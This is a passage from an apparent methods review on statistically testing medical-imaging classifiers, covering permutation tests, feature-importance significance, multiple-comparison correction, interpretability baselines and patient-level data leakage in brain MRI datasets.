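With 100 cases, chance variation alone, as in coin tosses, would give a measured accuracy a margin of error of about ±7 points, with a 5% chance of a larger error in each direction. The median sample was 89 in the 642 brain imaging studies that Varoquaux collected from several reviews and a literature search, so a typical reported accuracy of 75% could belong to a model whose real accuracy is 65%.

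Researchers often calculate the margin of error from the differences between the cross-validation groups, but this underestimates the margin because the groups are not independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, the calculated margin was at best 0.7 times the correct one.

Small studies in these reviews also tended to report higher accuracy than large ones. Varoquaux suggests that journals mostly publish the lucky results, though he notes that large studies may also include more varied patients and scanners, which would make prediction harder. Permutation tests would identify the weakest results, although journals could still select lucky ones. Only about 15% of studies that decoded brain activity from functional MRI used permutation tests, according to his rough literature search.

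### Which labels can change places

A permutation test is valid only if, without a real effect, every shuffled labelling would have been as likely as the real one. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Medical images often violate it because several images can come from the same patient and patients come in groups.

Suppose each of 60 test patients has 100 MRI slices, and the model gives all slices from one patient the same answer. It classifies 33 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 55% on the 6,000 slices. If the team shuffles the labels of individual slices, the shuffled accuracies will have a standard deviation of only 0.65 percentage points. No shuffling will come close to 55%, and 999 shufflings will give p = 0.001. But this method gives slices from the same patient different labels, which is impossible in real data because a patient either has Alzheimer's or does not. If the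 team shuffles by patient, so that all 100 slices keep a common label, the p-value is about 0.26. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, warn more generally that several data points from one person form subclasses, which can bias both accuracy and significance tests.

A similar problem arises when the proportion of people with the disease differs between hospitals. Suppose a test set has 100 people from a memory clinic, 80 of whom have Alzheimer's, and 100 from a general hospital, 20 of whom do. The clinic's scanner produces slightly brighter images. A model that has learned only to recognise the scanner can label everyone from the clinic as having Alzheimer's and everyone else as not having it. It will be right for 80 people at each hospital, or 160 out of 200.

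If the team shuffles the labels across both hospitals, each hospital ends up with about 50 patients and the model is right for about 100 people, so its actual score of 160 looks like overwhelming evidence of a disease signal. If the team shuffles only within each hospital, the clinic always has 80 patients and the general hospital 20, so the model scores 160 every time and p = 1.

A model that also recognises some signs of disease would do better than one that recognises only the scanner. For example, it might correct half of the scanner-based errors and make only a few new ones. It would then correctly identify 78 of the 80 patients and 10 of the 20 controls at the clinic, and 10 of the 20 patients and 78 of the 80 controls at the other hospital.

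| Model | Correct with the real labels | Average after shuffling everyone | Average after shuffling within hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises only the scanner | 160 | 100 | 160 |
| Recognises the scanner and some disease | 176 | 100 | 146 |

The last figure varies by chance by about four correct answers in either direction, so 176 is far outside the null distribution and p is again 0.001. An unrestricted shuffle gives both models the same p-value, and only the shuffle within hospitals can distinguish them.

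If the clinic had scanned only patients and the general hospital only controls, every shuffling of labels within each site would reproduce the real labels, and p would be 1 for any model. This is the correct result, since such data cannot separate the effects of the disease from those of the scanner. To separate them, the team would need controls from the clinic or patients from the general hospital.

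Researchers can also shuffle within narrow age bands to account for age, though the groups become small if they are also split by scanner and sex. Researchers can restrict the shuffling only by variables they recorded. If a hospital used one scanner for patients and another for controls and nobody wrote this down, shuffling within hospitals will not control for the difference.

### What the p-value means

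A p-value of 0.025 means that an analysis of unrelated images and labels would score at least this well about 25 times in 1,000. It is not the probability that the model has learned nothing, which also depends on how plausible a signal was before the study. A small p-value from a properly restricted test is good evidence of some association between the images and the labels in these data. Golland and Fischl emphasise that the test does not estimate how well the accuracy will generalise, and that it is valid only to the extent that the sample represents the population.

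The association may be too weak to be useful. A model that classifies 5,100 of 10,000 people correctly has a p-value of 0.02 but is right only 51% of the time. The association may also have the wrong cause. A model that recognises chest tubes can predict pneumothorax very well, and its p-value will be small in every hospital that treats pneumothorax with tubes.

A large p-value is weak evidence that there is nothing to learn. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, a test on 60 people has only about a 45% chance of reaching p < 0.05. With 200 people the chance rises to about 86%. The test also applies to only one way of learning from the images, so another classifier might find a signal that the first one missed. Researchers who report a negative result should therefore also report the smallest accuracy that their study was likely to detect.

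A small p-value also doesn't show how the model combines its features. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) adds a second test to the label test, shuffling each feature independently within the patient group and within the control group. This preserves each feature's relationship with the diagnosis but removes its relationship with the other features within each group. For example, a small hippocampus is more suspicious in a person with a large head. If a model uses this, its performance should fall when it is trained on data in which one person's hippocampal volume is paired with another person's head size.

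The label test uses only predictions and diagnoses, not heatmaps. The explanation methods in Siegel and colleagues' study gave opposite accounts of how one network used the area around the ventricles in multiple sclerosis. A permutation test of that network's predictions would have given the same p-value for both accounts, so even a very small p-value could not have shown which was correct.

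## How can the importance of one feature or region be tested against chance?

Researchers can test a single feature or region, such as a texture feature or the hippocampus, with two procedures that have confusingly similar names. Permutation feature importance shuffles one feature's values and measures how much accuracy the trained model loses. A label-permutation null shuffles the diagnoses and retrains the model to measure how large a feature's importance becomes by chance. A permutation test of the whole model cannot show whether a particular feature or region matters, because it produces only one p-value for the model's predictions.

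### Shuffling one feature

Breiman proposed permutation feature importance in 2001 for random forests. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives a general definition:

importance of feature j = average error with feature j shuffled − average error with the real data

Suppose a model calls a person "patient" if the hippocampus is smaller than 3.0 ml and ignores everything else. One shuffle of the volumes among six new people might look like this:

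| Diagnosis | Real volume (ml) | Model's answer | Shuffled volume (ml) | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2.4 | Patient | 3.1 | Control |
| Patient | 2.6 | Patient | 2.6 | Patient |
| Patient | 2.8 | Patient | 3.6 | Control |
| Control | 3.1 | Control | 2.4 | Patient |
| Control | 3.3 | Control | 3.3 | Control |
| Control | 3.6 | Control | 2.8 | Patient |

The number of correct answers falls from six to two. Over many shuffles, each person receives a volume below 3.0 ml half the time, so average accuracy is 50% and the importance of hippocampal volume is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The importance of age is zero, because shuffling the ages does not change this model's answers.

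Researchers usually repeat the shuffle and average the results. The model and the people stay the same each time, so the spread of the scores only shows how much they depend on the particular shuffle. That spread isn't enough for a significance test of the whole analysis, which depends on how important the feature would look if the team had trained the model on random diagnoses.

### Shuffling the labels

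Altmann and Tolosi (2010), in *Permutation importance*, proposed a test that does show this. Despite the paper's title, their method shuffles the labels and leaves the features alone. It works with any importance score:

1. Train the model on the real labels and record each feature's importance.
2. Shuffle the labels, retrain the model and record the importances again. Repeat this many times.
3. Compare each feature's real importance with its own importances from the shuffled labels.

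Suppose a team does this with 99 shuffles for two features of a brain MRI model:

| Feature | Real importance | Average with shuffled labels | Shuffles that reach the real importance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.10 | 0.09 | 30 of 99 | (1 + 30)/100 = 0.31 |
| Hippocampal volume | 0.08 | 0.05 | 2 of 99 | (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03 |

Texture ranks first in importance and hippocampal volume second, but texture's importance is almost as high when the labels are random. Of the two, only hippocampal volume has evidence that its importance exceeds chance.

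Features can differ this much by chance because a decision tree has more ways to split a feature that takes many values, and so more opportunities to fit noise. Altmann and Tolosi demonstrated this with 31 random features that had between 2 and 32 categories and were unrelated to the label. A random forest gave more importance to the features with more categories, and the p-values removed this bias. In another simulation, with 100 cases and 500 features, they made 12 features informative to different degrees. The ordinary importance score ranked only the five strongest correctly, while the p-values from 50 or more shuffles ranked the eight strongest correctly.

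The main drawback is the amount of computation, since every shuffle requires training a new model. *The revival of the Gini importance?* calls this infeasible for genomic data. Altmann and Tolosi recommend 50 to 100 shuffles and fit a smooth curve, such as a bell curve, to the importances each feature receives across them. The curve can give p-values far below 0.01, the smallest that 99 shuffles allow without it, but these p-values depend on the curve's shape in a tail where there are no data. *The revival of the Gini importance?* describes a method that needs no retraining. If an importance score is unbiased, noise features should score below zero as often as above it, so the negative scores and their mirror images together approximate the null distribution.

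Shuffling the labels removes the signal from all features at once. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* calls this the complete null hypothesis. The p-value of 0.03 for hippocampal volume therefore comes from a comparison with models that had no signal to learn, so it does not show that hippocampal volume adds information beyond the other features.

### The dead salmon

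The example had two features, but a brain map has thousands of voxels. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the common threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

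With 8,064 tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance. It is not surprising that sixteen passed, because the researchers had smoothed the images, as is usual, which makes neighbouring voxels share noise and tend to pass together. Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with two standard corrections. Familywise error correction limits the probability of even one false finding anywhere in the image. False discovery rate correction limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. No voxel passed either correction, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

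A typical functional scan of a human brain has about 130,000 voxels, so the uncorrected threshold would produce about 130 false findings. Many researchers used that threshold or a similar one. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. Studies of structural scans have the same problem. *Structural magnetic resonance imaging in dystonia*, a review of research on a movement disorder, found 11 studies with no documented correction.

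### Correcting a whole map

The Bonferroni correction would also have eliminated the salmon's 16 voxels, but it is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels resemble each other. The maximum-statistic method adapts to the resemblance. A team can use it on a heatmap as follows:

1. Compute the average heatmap of the model trained on the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels, retrain and compute the average heatmap again. Repeat this many times.
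3. For each region, subtract the average of its shuffled scores and divide by their standard deviation.
4. In each shuffled map, keep only the highest of these standardised scores, wherever it occurs.
5. Call a region significant if its real score is higher than 95% of those maxima.

If the labels have no connection with the images, the probability that at least one region passes is about 5%, however many regions there are. Suppose the team has 14 regions whose scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The threshold is then 2.68 standard deviations. A score of 2.4 for the ventricles would have a p-value of 0.008 on its own, but about 0.11 after correction, which is the probability that at least one of the 14 regions scores this high by chance. A score of 3.4 for the hippocampus would have a corrected p-value of 0.005.

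The gain over Bonferroni is clearest when features are copies of one another. In the lung nodule example, a feature needed a correlation of 0.39 with the diagnosis to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 features. If those features were 100 groups of ten identical copies, the maximum-statistic threshold would be about 0.34, because only 100 distinct features could score high by chance.

Heatmaps need the standardisation in step 3. Some explanation methods give high scores to sharp borders regardless of the labels, so the edge of the ventricles might be bright in every shuffled map. Standardisation compares each region with its own usual brightness in the shuffled maps. Without it, the ventricles would set the threshold for the whole brain, and a real but fainter signal in the hippocampus could not pass.

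Chance findings are usually small, so cluster-size methods apply a voxel threshold and then keep only connected groups of voxels above a minimum size. Researchers choose the minimum so that noise rarely produces a cluster that large anywhere in the brain. For example, *Novel Biomarkers of Physical Activity Maintenance in Midlife Women* estimated how smooth the images were and simulated noise of the same smoothness. This gave a minimum of 15 voxels for one type of scan and 70 for another, both with a voxel threshold of p < 0.001.

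These methods are good at finding weak effects that cover a wide area, but they can miss a strong effect in a small structure. They also test each cluster as a whole, so a significant cluster that covers the hippocampus and its surroundings does not prove that the hippocampus is involved. For heatmaps, the minimum cluster size should come from maps computed in the same way on shuffled labels. Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid over the whole scan, so even noise forms large blobs, which a minimum of 15 voxels would not exclude.

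Any strict threshold hides information too. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) show four very different patterns of brain activity that look identical once everything below the threshold is hidden. In one, both sides of the brain respond, and another is probably an artefact. They recommend outlining the significant regions and fading the rest instead of removing it. This would also help readers of a heatmap, because a second bright area just below the threshold could change how they interpret the first.

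### Significance maps for linear classifiers

*Analytic estimation of statistical significance maps for support vector machine based multi-variate image analysis and classification* (Gaonkar and Davatzikos, 2013) shows how to estimate the null distribution for linear classifiers without retraining. A linear support vector machine separates patients from controls with the widest possible margin. When there are many more voxels than people, nearly every scan lies exactly on the edge of the margin, with a score of +1 for patients and −1 for controls, even when the labels are random.

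The weights are then the smallest ones that solve one equation per person, and the solution has a simple form. With yᵢ = +1 or −1 for the label of person i, the weight of voxel j is

wⱼ = Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ yᵢ

The numbers Cⱼᵢ depend only on the scans. Shuffling the labels changes the signs in this sum but nothing else. For equal groups, the weight's average over all shuffles is therefore zero and its variance is about Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ². A sum of many small random terms roughly follows a bell curve, so the team can calculate

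zⱼ = wⱼ / √(Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ²)

and read off a p-value for every voxel. Gaonkar and Davatzikos report that this is more than a thousand times faster than actually shuffling and retraining.

The map of p-values still needs correction for the number of voxels. The p-values also test the classifier's weights, and a classifier can give a large weight to a voxel that has no association with the disease but helps cancel noise in other voxels. The method does not apply to deep networks, because their weights are not a simple sum over the labels.

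### What to compare a deep network with

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need the same kind of statistical test as brain maps. It uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain nothing relevant, such as a network with random weights. The proposed test computes a score T for the explanation of the real network, repeats the entire analysis on a set of comparison networks, and counts how many score at least T. The usual permutation formula then converts that count into a p-value. Twenty comparison networks are enough to reach p < 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048, so the test is practical even for a network that takes an hour to train.

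The formula is the easy part. The meaning of the p-value depends on the comparison networks:

| Comparison networks | What they share with the real one | What a small p-value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on shuffled labels | Images, design and training procedure | The result depends on a link between images and diagnoses |
| Random weights | Images and design | Training contributed to the result |
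| Random weights in some layers only | Images, design and the other trained layers | What those layers learned contributed |
| Partly trained | Images, design and early training | Later training contributed |

Experiments with language models in the same paper show how much the choice of comparison matters. The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect some property from a network's internal activity. Using 1,000 sentences and the language model BERT, they trained probes to recognise whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at none did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a test of grammar, the probes significantly outperformed those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

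The other layers may still contain information about grammar. Different words produce different activity even in a random network, and the probe can use those differences. In another experiment, the researchers tried to predict the location of places from their names. They kept the trained word representations of a model called Pythia and randomised only the layers above. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation, and the output of the random layers still explained 38%. The trained network's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they had learned something about geography beyond what the word representations contained.

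A brain MRI network would probably behave the same way. A network with random weights still responds differently to wide and narrow ventricles, so a probe might detect Alzheimer's disease from its activity. If the trained network did no better, its training would have added nothing, but the association between ventricles and Alzheimer's would still be real. Shuffled labels are therefore the better comparison here too when the claim is about disease.

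The choice of T also matters. For heatmaps, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests the correlation between each region's score and the actual effect of changing that region. This measures faithfulness well, but a network that has memorised random labels can also have a perfectly faithful heatmap. A team that combined this T with shuffled labels might therefore get a large p-value even for a network that had learned a real disease signal. A better T for detecting such a signal would be the loss of accuracy on new patients when the team covers the hippocampus.

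### Testing a region that the model chose

Researchers sometimes want to test a region because the explanation highlighted it, but using an ordinary test on the same image is double dipping. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, offer a correction for microscope slides of tissue. The slides are so large that software cuts them into patches, and the training data usually contain only one diagnosis per slide. The classifier gives each patch an attention score, and pathologists may read high-scoring patches as suspicious.

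Hashimoto and colleagues test whether a patch with high attention differs from normal tissue. They look for the most similar patches in a set of normal slides, pick the most central of them as a reference, and measure the distance between the reference and the patch. An ordinary test of that distance is wrong because of how the patch and the reference are chosen. Choosing patches for their high attention favours unusual ones, which makes the p-values too small, while choosing a similar reference shortens the distance and makes them too large.

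Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the result only with other results that would have led to the same choices. Suppose some measurement of normal patches follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a team tests only patches that measure more than 2. A patch at 2.3 has an ordinary p-value of 0.011. But only 2.3% of normal patches get past 2 at all, and almost half of those also get past 2.3. The selective p-value is

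0.0107 / 0.0228 = 0.47

To reach p < 0.05, the patch would have to measure about 3.05. Hashimoto and colleagues do the same with distances, calculating the p-value within the range of distances that would have left both the attention choice and the reference unchanged.

In their simulations, the ordinary test made both errors. With a moderate attention threshold, the choice of reference had the stronger effect and the test was too cautious. With an extreme threshold, which only one in 10,000 normal patches passes, its false positive rate was far above 5%. The selective test's false positive rate stayed close to 5% in both cases.

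They then applied the method to real slides from CAMELYON16, a public collection for detecting the spread of cancer:

| Test | Significant patches, 30 normal slides | Significant patches, 9 tumour slides |
|---|---|---|
| Selective inference | 3.7% of 297 | 57.0% of 1,962 |
| Bonferroni correction | 0% of 297 | 11.7% of 1,962 |

The low rate in normal slides is encouraging, and the selective test clearly finds more than Bonferroni. In one tumour slide, a large area with high attention was not significantly different from normal tissue, so the test can also help readers avoid overreading an attention map. However, tumour slides also contain normal tissue, and nobody knows how many of the 1,962 patches should have been significant. Each p-value applies to a single patch. The tumour slides had more than 200 selected patches on average, and a slide with 200 selected normal patches would still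 produce about ten false findings.

The method assumes that the noise in the image features follows a bell curve of known width, but Hashimoto and colleagues had to estimate that width from other normal slides. All the slides came from one hospital to avoid differences in staining. A patch from another hospital might differ significantly from the reference just because of its stain. A significant result shows only that the patch differs from one normal patch, not that it contains cancer or that the classifier used it correctly.

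### Explaining a difference between two groups

Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, start from a test instead of a classifier. A neural network trained on other data turns each image into a list of numbers. For groups of n and m images, the test statistic is

S = nm/(n + m) × (distance between the two groups' average lists)²

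To get a p-value, they shuffle the images between the groups and recompute S, which is fast because the network stays the same. They explain a significant result in two ways. First, they measure each image's influence by how much S falls when they remove that image. Second, they compute a heatmap, much as in Grad-CAM, that shows which parts of an image S is most sensitive to.

They tried the influence scores on 200 photographs of healthy retinas and 200 of retinas damaged by diabetes. When they removed the images with the highest influence, the p-value rose. This is weak evidence for the method, because they removed the images whose removal lowers S. Influence also increased with the severity of the disease, which is better evidence because S used only the division into healthy and damaged. Mild cases often had negative influence, meaning they made the groups more alike.

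For the heatmaps, the researchers used brain MRI from an Alzheimer's study and divided the scans into two groups by the volume of the hippocampus. The heatmaps correctly highlighted the hippocampus and the area around it. Because the researchers had defined the groups by hippocampal volume, the experiment tests whether the method can recover a known difference and provides little evidence about Alzheimer's disease.

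The p-value also applies to the difference between the groups, not to the heatmap. Two groups can differ significantly even when the map highlights the wrong place. Testing the map would be simple here because nothing needs retraining. After each shuffle of the groups, the researchers could recompute the heatmaps and record how bright the brightest region is, as in the maximum-statistic method. To pass, the hippocampus would have to be brighter than the brightest region in 95% of the shuffled maps.

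### Correlated features

All of these tests are harder to interpret when features are correlated, and permutation feature importance is affected most. For example, a person with a small left hippocampus usually has a small right one too. Shuffling only the left volumes produces records that pair a very small hippocampus with a large one, a combination absent from the training data. The importance score then depends on the model's predictions for these unrealistic cases.

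For a linear model the effect is easy to calculate. Shuffling feature j changes a prediction by its weight wⱼ times the difference between two people's values. If we measure error by its square, and the model's errors are unrelated to the feature, the importance is

2 × wⱼ² × variance of feature j

Suppose the left and right volumes are always equal and have a variance of 1. The three models below then make identical predictions for every real person:

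| Weights (left, right) | Importance of left | Importance of right | Importance when shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ½, ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5, −4 | 50 | 32 | 2 |

In the second model, the features share the signal, so both look weak. With ten equal copies, each would have an importance of 0.02. In the third model, the two large weights cancel out in real people but not in impossible ones, so both features look very important. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that permutation importance depends heavily on predictions for such impossible people and tends to overstate the importance of correlated features. In genetics, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) found that this overstatement can produce false signals.

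*TRIP* (2025) provides a test for detecting unreliable importance scores. It measures how far the shuffled cases lie from the real ones and compares this distance with the distance produced by shuffling a baseline feature. If the two distances differ significantly, the importance score is unreliable, but the test does not supply a better one.

Shuffling the labels avoids creating impossible cases because each person's features stay together. Altmann and Tolosi simulated groups of up to 50 correlated features. In the largest group, each feature's ordinary importance was close to zero, so a researcher would probably have discarded them all. Their p-values were still significant, because importance was also divided among the correlated features in the models trained on shuffled labels. But a feature that is only correlated with the real signal can also be significant, so these p-values cannot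 show which feature in a group matters.

Conditional importance deals with this by shuffling a feature only among people who are similar in the other features. A team would swap left volumes only between people with nearly the same right volume, which keeps the cases realistic and measures what the left volume adds to the right. In the example, both sides would correctly score zero in all three models, because either volume is redundant when the model has the other. But a careless reader would conclude from these scores that the hippocampus does not matter.

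Retraining the model without the feature is a similar test, but it requires training another model. The subtitle of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* states that variable importance needs "at least One More Model". Siegel and colleagues tested a whole region this way by blanking out the hippocampus and retraining their network. A retrained network has learned from images with the blank area, so its loss of accuracy reflects the missing information and not the unfamiliar appearance of the image.

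Grouped importance is the better choice when the claim is about the hippocampus as a whole. Shuffling both volumes together, with each pair kept intact, gives an importance of 2 for all three models. The group can still be correlated with other features, such as ventricle size, which causes the same problem at the group level.

Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, propose a version that needs no shuffling, for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. They sum the group's contributions for each person, take the absolute value of the total, and average over everyone. Two identical features each get half of the pair's importance. If two correlated features push the prediction in opposite directions, the pair can be less important than either feature alone. The score takes little compute,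 but like SHAP it can be high in a model that has memorised random labels.

A team that tests features in groups should define the groups, for example from an anatomical atlas, before it sees the importance scores. If it instead groups the features that scored highest, it has to repeat that selection each time it shuffles the labels, or the group's p-value will be too small.

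## Which data count as held out in medical imaging?

Held-out cases play no part in building a model, but in medical imaging a "case" can be a slice, a scan or a person. An MRI scan is a stack of slices, and one patient may have several scans. Suppose a team shuffles 1,600 slices, eight from each of 200 people, and sets aside a fifth for testing. The test slices are held out, but almost all the people they came from also have slices in the training set. This is leakage, which means that information about the test cases has reached model development.

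Whether a split is good enough depends on the claim that the team wants to make:

| Level of the split | What a good test score supports |
|---|---|
| Slice or image | The model can label further images of people in the training set |
| Visit | The model can label other scans of people in the training set |
| Patient | The model can diagnose new people from the same hospitals and scanners |
| Scanner | The model can diagnose new people on a machine absent from training |
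| Hospital | The model can diagnose new people at a hospital absent from training |
| Date | The model can diagnose new people in a later period |

Splits by scanner, hospital or date support these claims only if they also keep all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split. A split by date does not guarantee this, because a patient scanned in 2022 may be scanned again in 2025.

Splitting by visit can make sense for a model that will follow the same people for years. A diagnostic model has to work on people who have not yet been diagnosed, so its test set must at least contain different patients from its training set.

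### Recognising the patient

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much the level of the split matters. They took eight horizontal slices from each person's brain scan, choosing the slices with the most varied brightness, and trained three networks to tell patients from controls. They ran every experiment twice. In one version they pooled all the slices and divided them at random. In the other they kept all of a person's slices together. The ranges below cover the three networks:

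| Data | People | Accuracy, split by patient | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS archive | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI archive | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples from OASIS | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI archive | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's, one clinic | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

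Yagis and colleagues randomly labeled each of the 200 people "patient" or "control" and gave all eight of a person's slices the same label. Accuracy was between 49.3% and 53.4% when they split the data by patient, close to chance, as expected with random labels. When they split by slice, it was between 93.7% and 95.9%, almost as high as with the real diagnoses.

The networks could reach this score by recognising people. Slices from one brain look alike. If a fifth of the slices are in the test set, a test slice has on average 5.6 of its seven companions in the training set, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 78,000. A network that has memorised "this brain goes with 'patient'" can give the same answer for another slice of the same brain, and it will be right because the label belongs to the person. If it recognises the person in a share r of the test slices and guesses for the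 rest, then

accuracy = r + (1 − r)/2

An accuracy of 95% therefore requires recognising the person in 90% of the slices. A permutation test that repeated the same slice-level split would reveal the problem, because the scores on shuffled labels would also be about 95%.

For Parkinson's disease, the networks could not distinguish newly diagnosed patients from controls when the data were split by patient, but a split by slice would have let a team report over 90% accuracy. The gap between the two splits was wider with 34 people than with 200, because the networks did less well on new people while their scores from the split by slice were at least as high.

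Yagis and colleagues found nine published studies of Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment that clearly split their data by slice, with reported accuracies from 90% to nearly 100%. One reported 96.25% on 200 people from OASIS. Yagis and colleagues trained a similar network on the same people but split the data by patient, and it reached only 66%. Their networks overfitted heavily, so better training might have narrowed this gap. The problem has not gone away. About 31% of the studies in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 review, used slices or patches, and few of these reported whether they had split by patient.

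Glavaški and Velicki (2022), in *More slices, less truth*, tested whether a network can recognise patients. They used heart MRI from 45 people in four groups, three with heart disease and one healthy. The network assigned the wrong group to 1% to 2% of test images when the test set was a random tenth of all the images, and to 47% to 49% when the test images came from new people. They then trained the network to name the person instead of the group, and it chose the wrong person out of 45 for 0.4% to 1.5% of images. The error for new people is imprecise because each test set contained just one person per group, but the naming experiment leaves little doubt that a network can identify individuals from their heart images.

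If people have several scans, splitting the data by scan instead of by slice can still put the same person in both the training and test sets. Rumala (2023), in *How You Split Matters*, trained a network on repeated three-dimensional brain scans from 111 people, who had Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. Accuracy in cross-validation was 67% with a split by person and 97% with a split by visit. It was 81% when the split came after augmentation, which had added flipped and rotated copies of each scan. On 26 new people, all three versions scored between 39% and 42%, where guessing would give 33%. The fall from 67% to 42% shows that a split by patient does not guarantee an accurate estimate, particularly with so few people.

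A heatmap can make a network seem to detect dementia when it is recognising individual people. Ventricle shape differs from person to person, so it could help a network tell people apart. A heatmap that highlights the ventricles would then look like evidence about dementia even if the diagnoses were random.

### Audits of public brain tumour datasets

Many brain tumour classifiers rely on one public collection of 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, or about 13 slices per patient. Later collections mix these slices with images from other sources and leave out the patient identifiers, so users cannot easily split the data by patient.

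*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) recovered some of the patient identifiers by matching images to the original slices. It traced 201 of the 1,600 official test images in the most widely used mixed collection. For 192 of these (95.5%), the training set contained another slice from the same patient. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) audited the current release of the collection and found the same for 296 of 305 traceable test images (97%). The share is unknown for test images that neither audit could trace.

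Both audits also looked for near-duplicates, which are copies of one image that may differ in size or compression. These are hard to identify because all brain scans look rather similar. A common image-fingerprinting method flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection that Vangala and colleagues used as a duplicate-free control. They therefore shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and counted two images as near-duplicates if their correlation was at least 0.98. By this measure, 28.8% of the brain tumour test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Asare found 35.6% using a somewhat different criterion.

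Researchers have tried three corrections. Vangala and colleagues removed the near-duplicates from the test set and rescored the same nine networks. Asare removed the near-duplicates and the images known to share a patient with the training set. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, went back to the original 3,064 slices, which have identifiers, and retrained four networks, keeping each patient's slices together.

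| Audit | Correction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vangala and colleagues | Near-duplicates removed from the test set | 88.7% on average | 89.6% on average |
| Asare | Near-duplicates and known shared patients removed from the test set | 94.5–95.6% | 90.3–91.7% |
| Li and Oluwadare | Networks retrained with a split by patient | 96.7–98.2% | 92.5–94.6% |

(Asare's figures are plain accuracy. The others are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class.)

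Removing duplicates alone changed almost nothing. Vangala and colleagues suggest that the duplicated images may have been no easier than the rest, or that the networks had not memorised individual images. The test set may still have been unsound, because the remaining images could come from patients who were also in the training set.

Asare's lower scores are also hard to interpret because the correction changed the mix of test images. It removed nearly all the images that Asare had traced to the original 3,064 slices. The six main networks were at least 98% accurate on those images, but only 80% to 85% accurate on images from another source, which therefore made up a larger share of the remaining test set. However, the traced images may have been easy because the networks had seen the same patients in training.

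Li and Oluwadare made the fairest comparison, since they tested the same images under both splits and matched the size and class counts of each group. The difference was only three to five percentage points, but that is a large share of the total error. The ResNet50 network had a balanced error of 6.1% when the data were split by patient and 1.8% when they were split by image, so leakage would have hidden about 70% of the error. The difference is smaller than in the experiments by Yagis and colleagues, probably because these networks already classified tumours well in new patients, which left little room for improvement.

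They also tried to isolate the cause by keeping the test images fixed and replacing some training slices from other patients with slices from the test patients. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 5.9 points in four comparisons, but only one rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Slices from one patient also share a scanner and a tumour position, so patient recognition may not fully explain the higher accuracy.

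Heatmaps did not help find the leaked images. Vangala and colleagues found that 29.1% of the attribution lay outside the brain for test images with a near-duplicate in the training set, compared with 28.1% for the others. A simple model using only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, distinguished images with tumours from those without at a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, so even a perfect split by patient would still leave shortcuts in this collection.

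### Selecting features before cross-validation

Double dipping is also a form of leakage, and it can occur even when the patients are properly separated. Demircioğlu measured its effect in radiomics by comparing feature selection before cross-validation with the correct method, which repeats the selection in each round using only that round's training patients.

The incorrect order gave a higher AUROC on every dataset, by 0.02 to 0.149. On the prostate MRI data, which had the most features per patient, it gave 1.0, compared with 0.854 for the correct order. In one lung cancer dataset, the AUROC was 0.770 instead of 0.621, which made a weak model look useful. The smallest difference came from a dataset with almost as many patients as features. Across the ten datasets, the number of patients per feature correlated at −0.72 with the size of the bias.

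Filling in missing values or putting features on a common scale before the split can also leak information from the test patients into training. Demircioğlu did both on the full data to isolate the effect of feature selection, and expected little bias because neither step uses the diagnoses.

Even the figures from the correct order are probably a little too high. For each dataset, Demircioğlu tried many combinations of selection method, number of features and classifier, and reported the one with the best cross-validated AUROC. The reported score therefore comes from the same test patients used to choose the combination.

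### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation separates the choice from the score by putting one cross-validation inside another. With five groups at each level, it works like this:

1. Divide the patients into five outer groups and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining patients into five inner groups.
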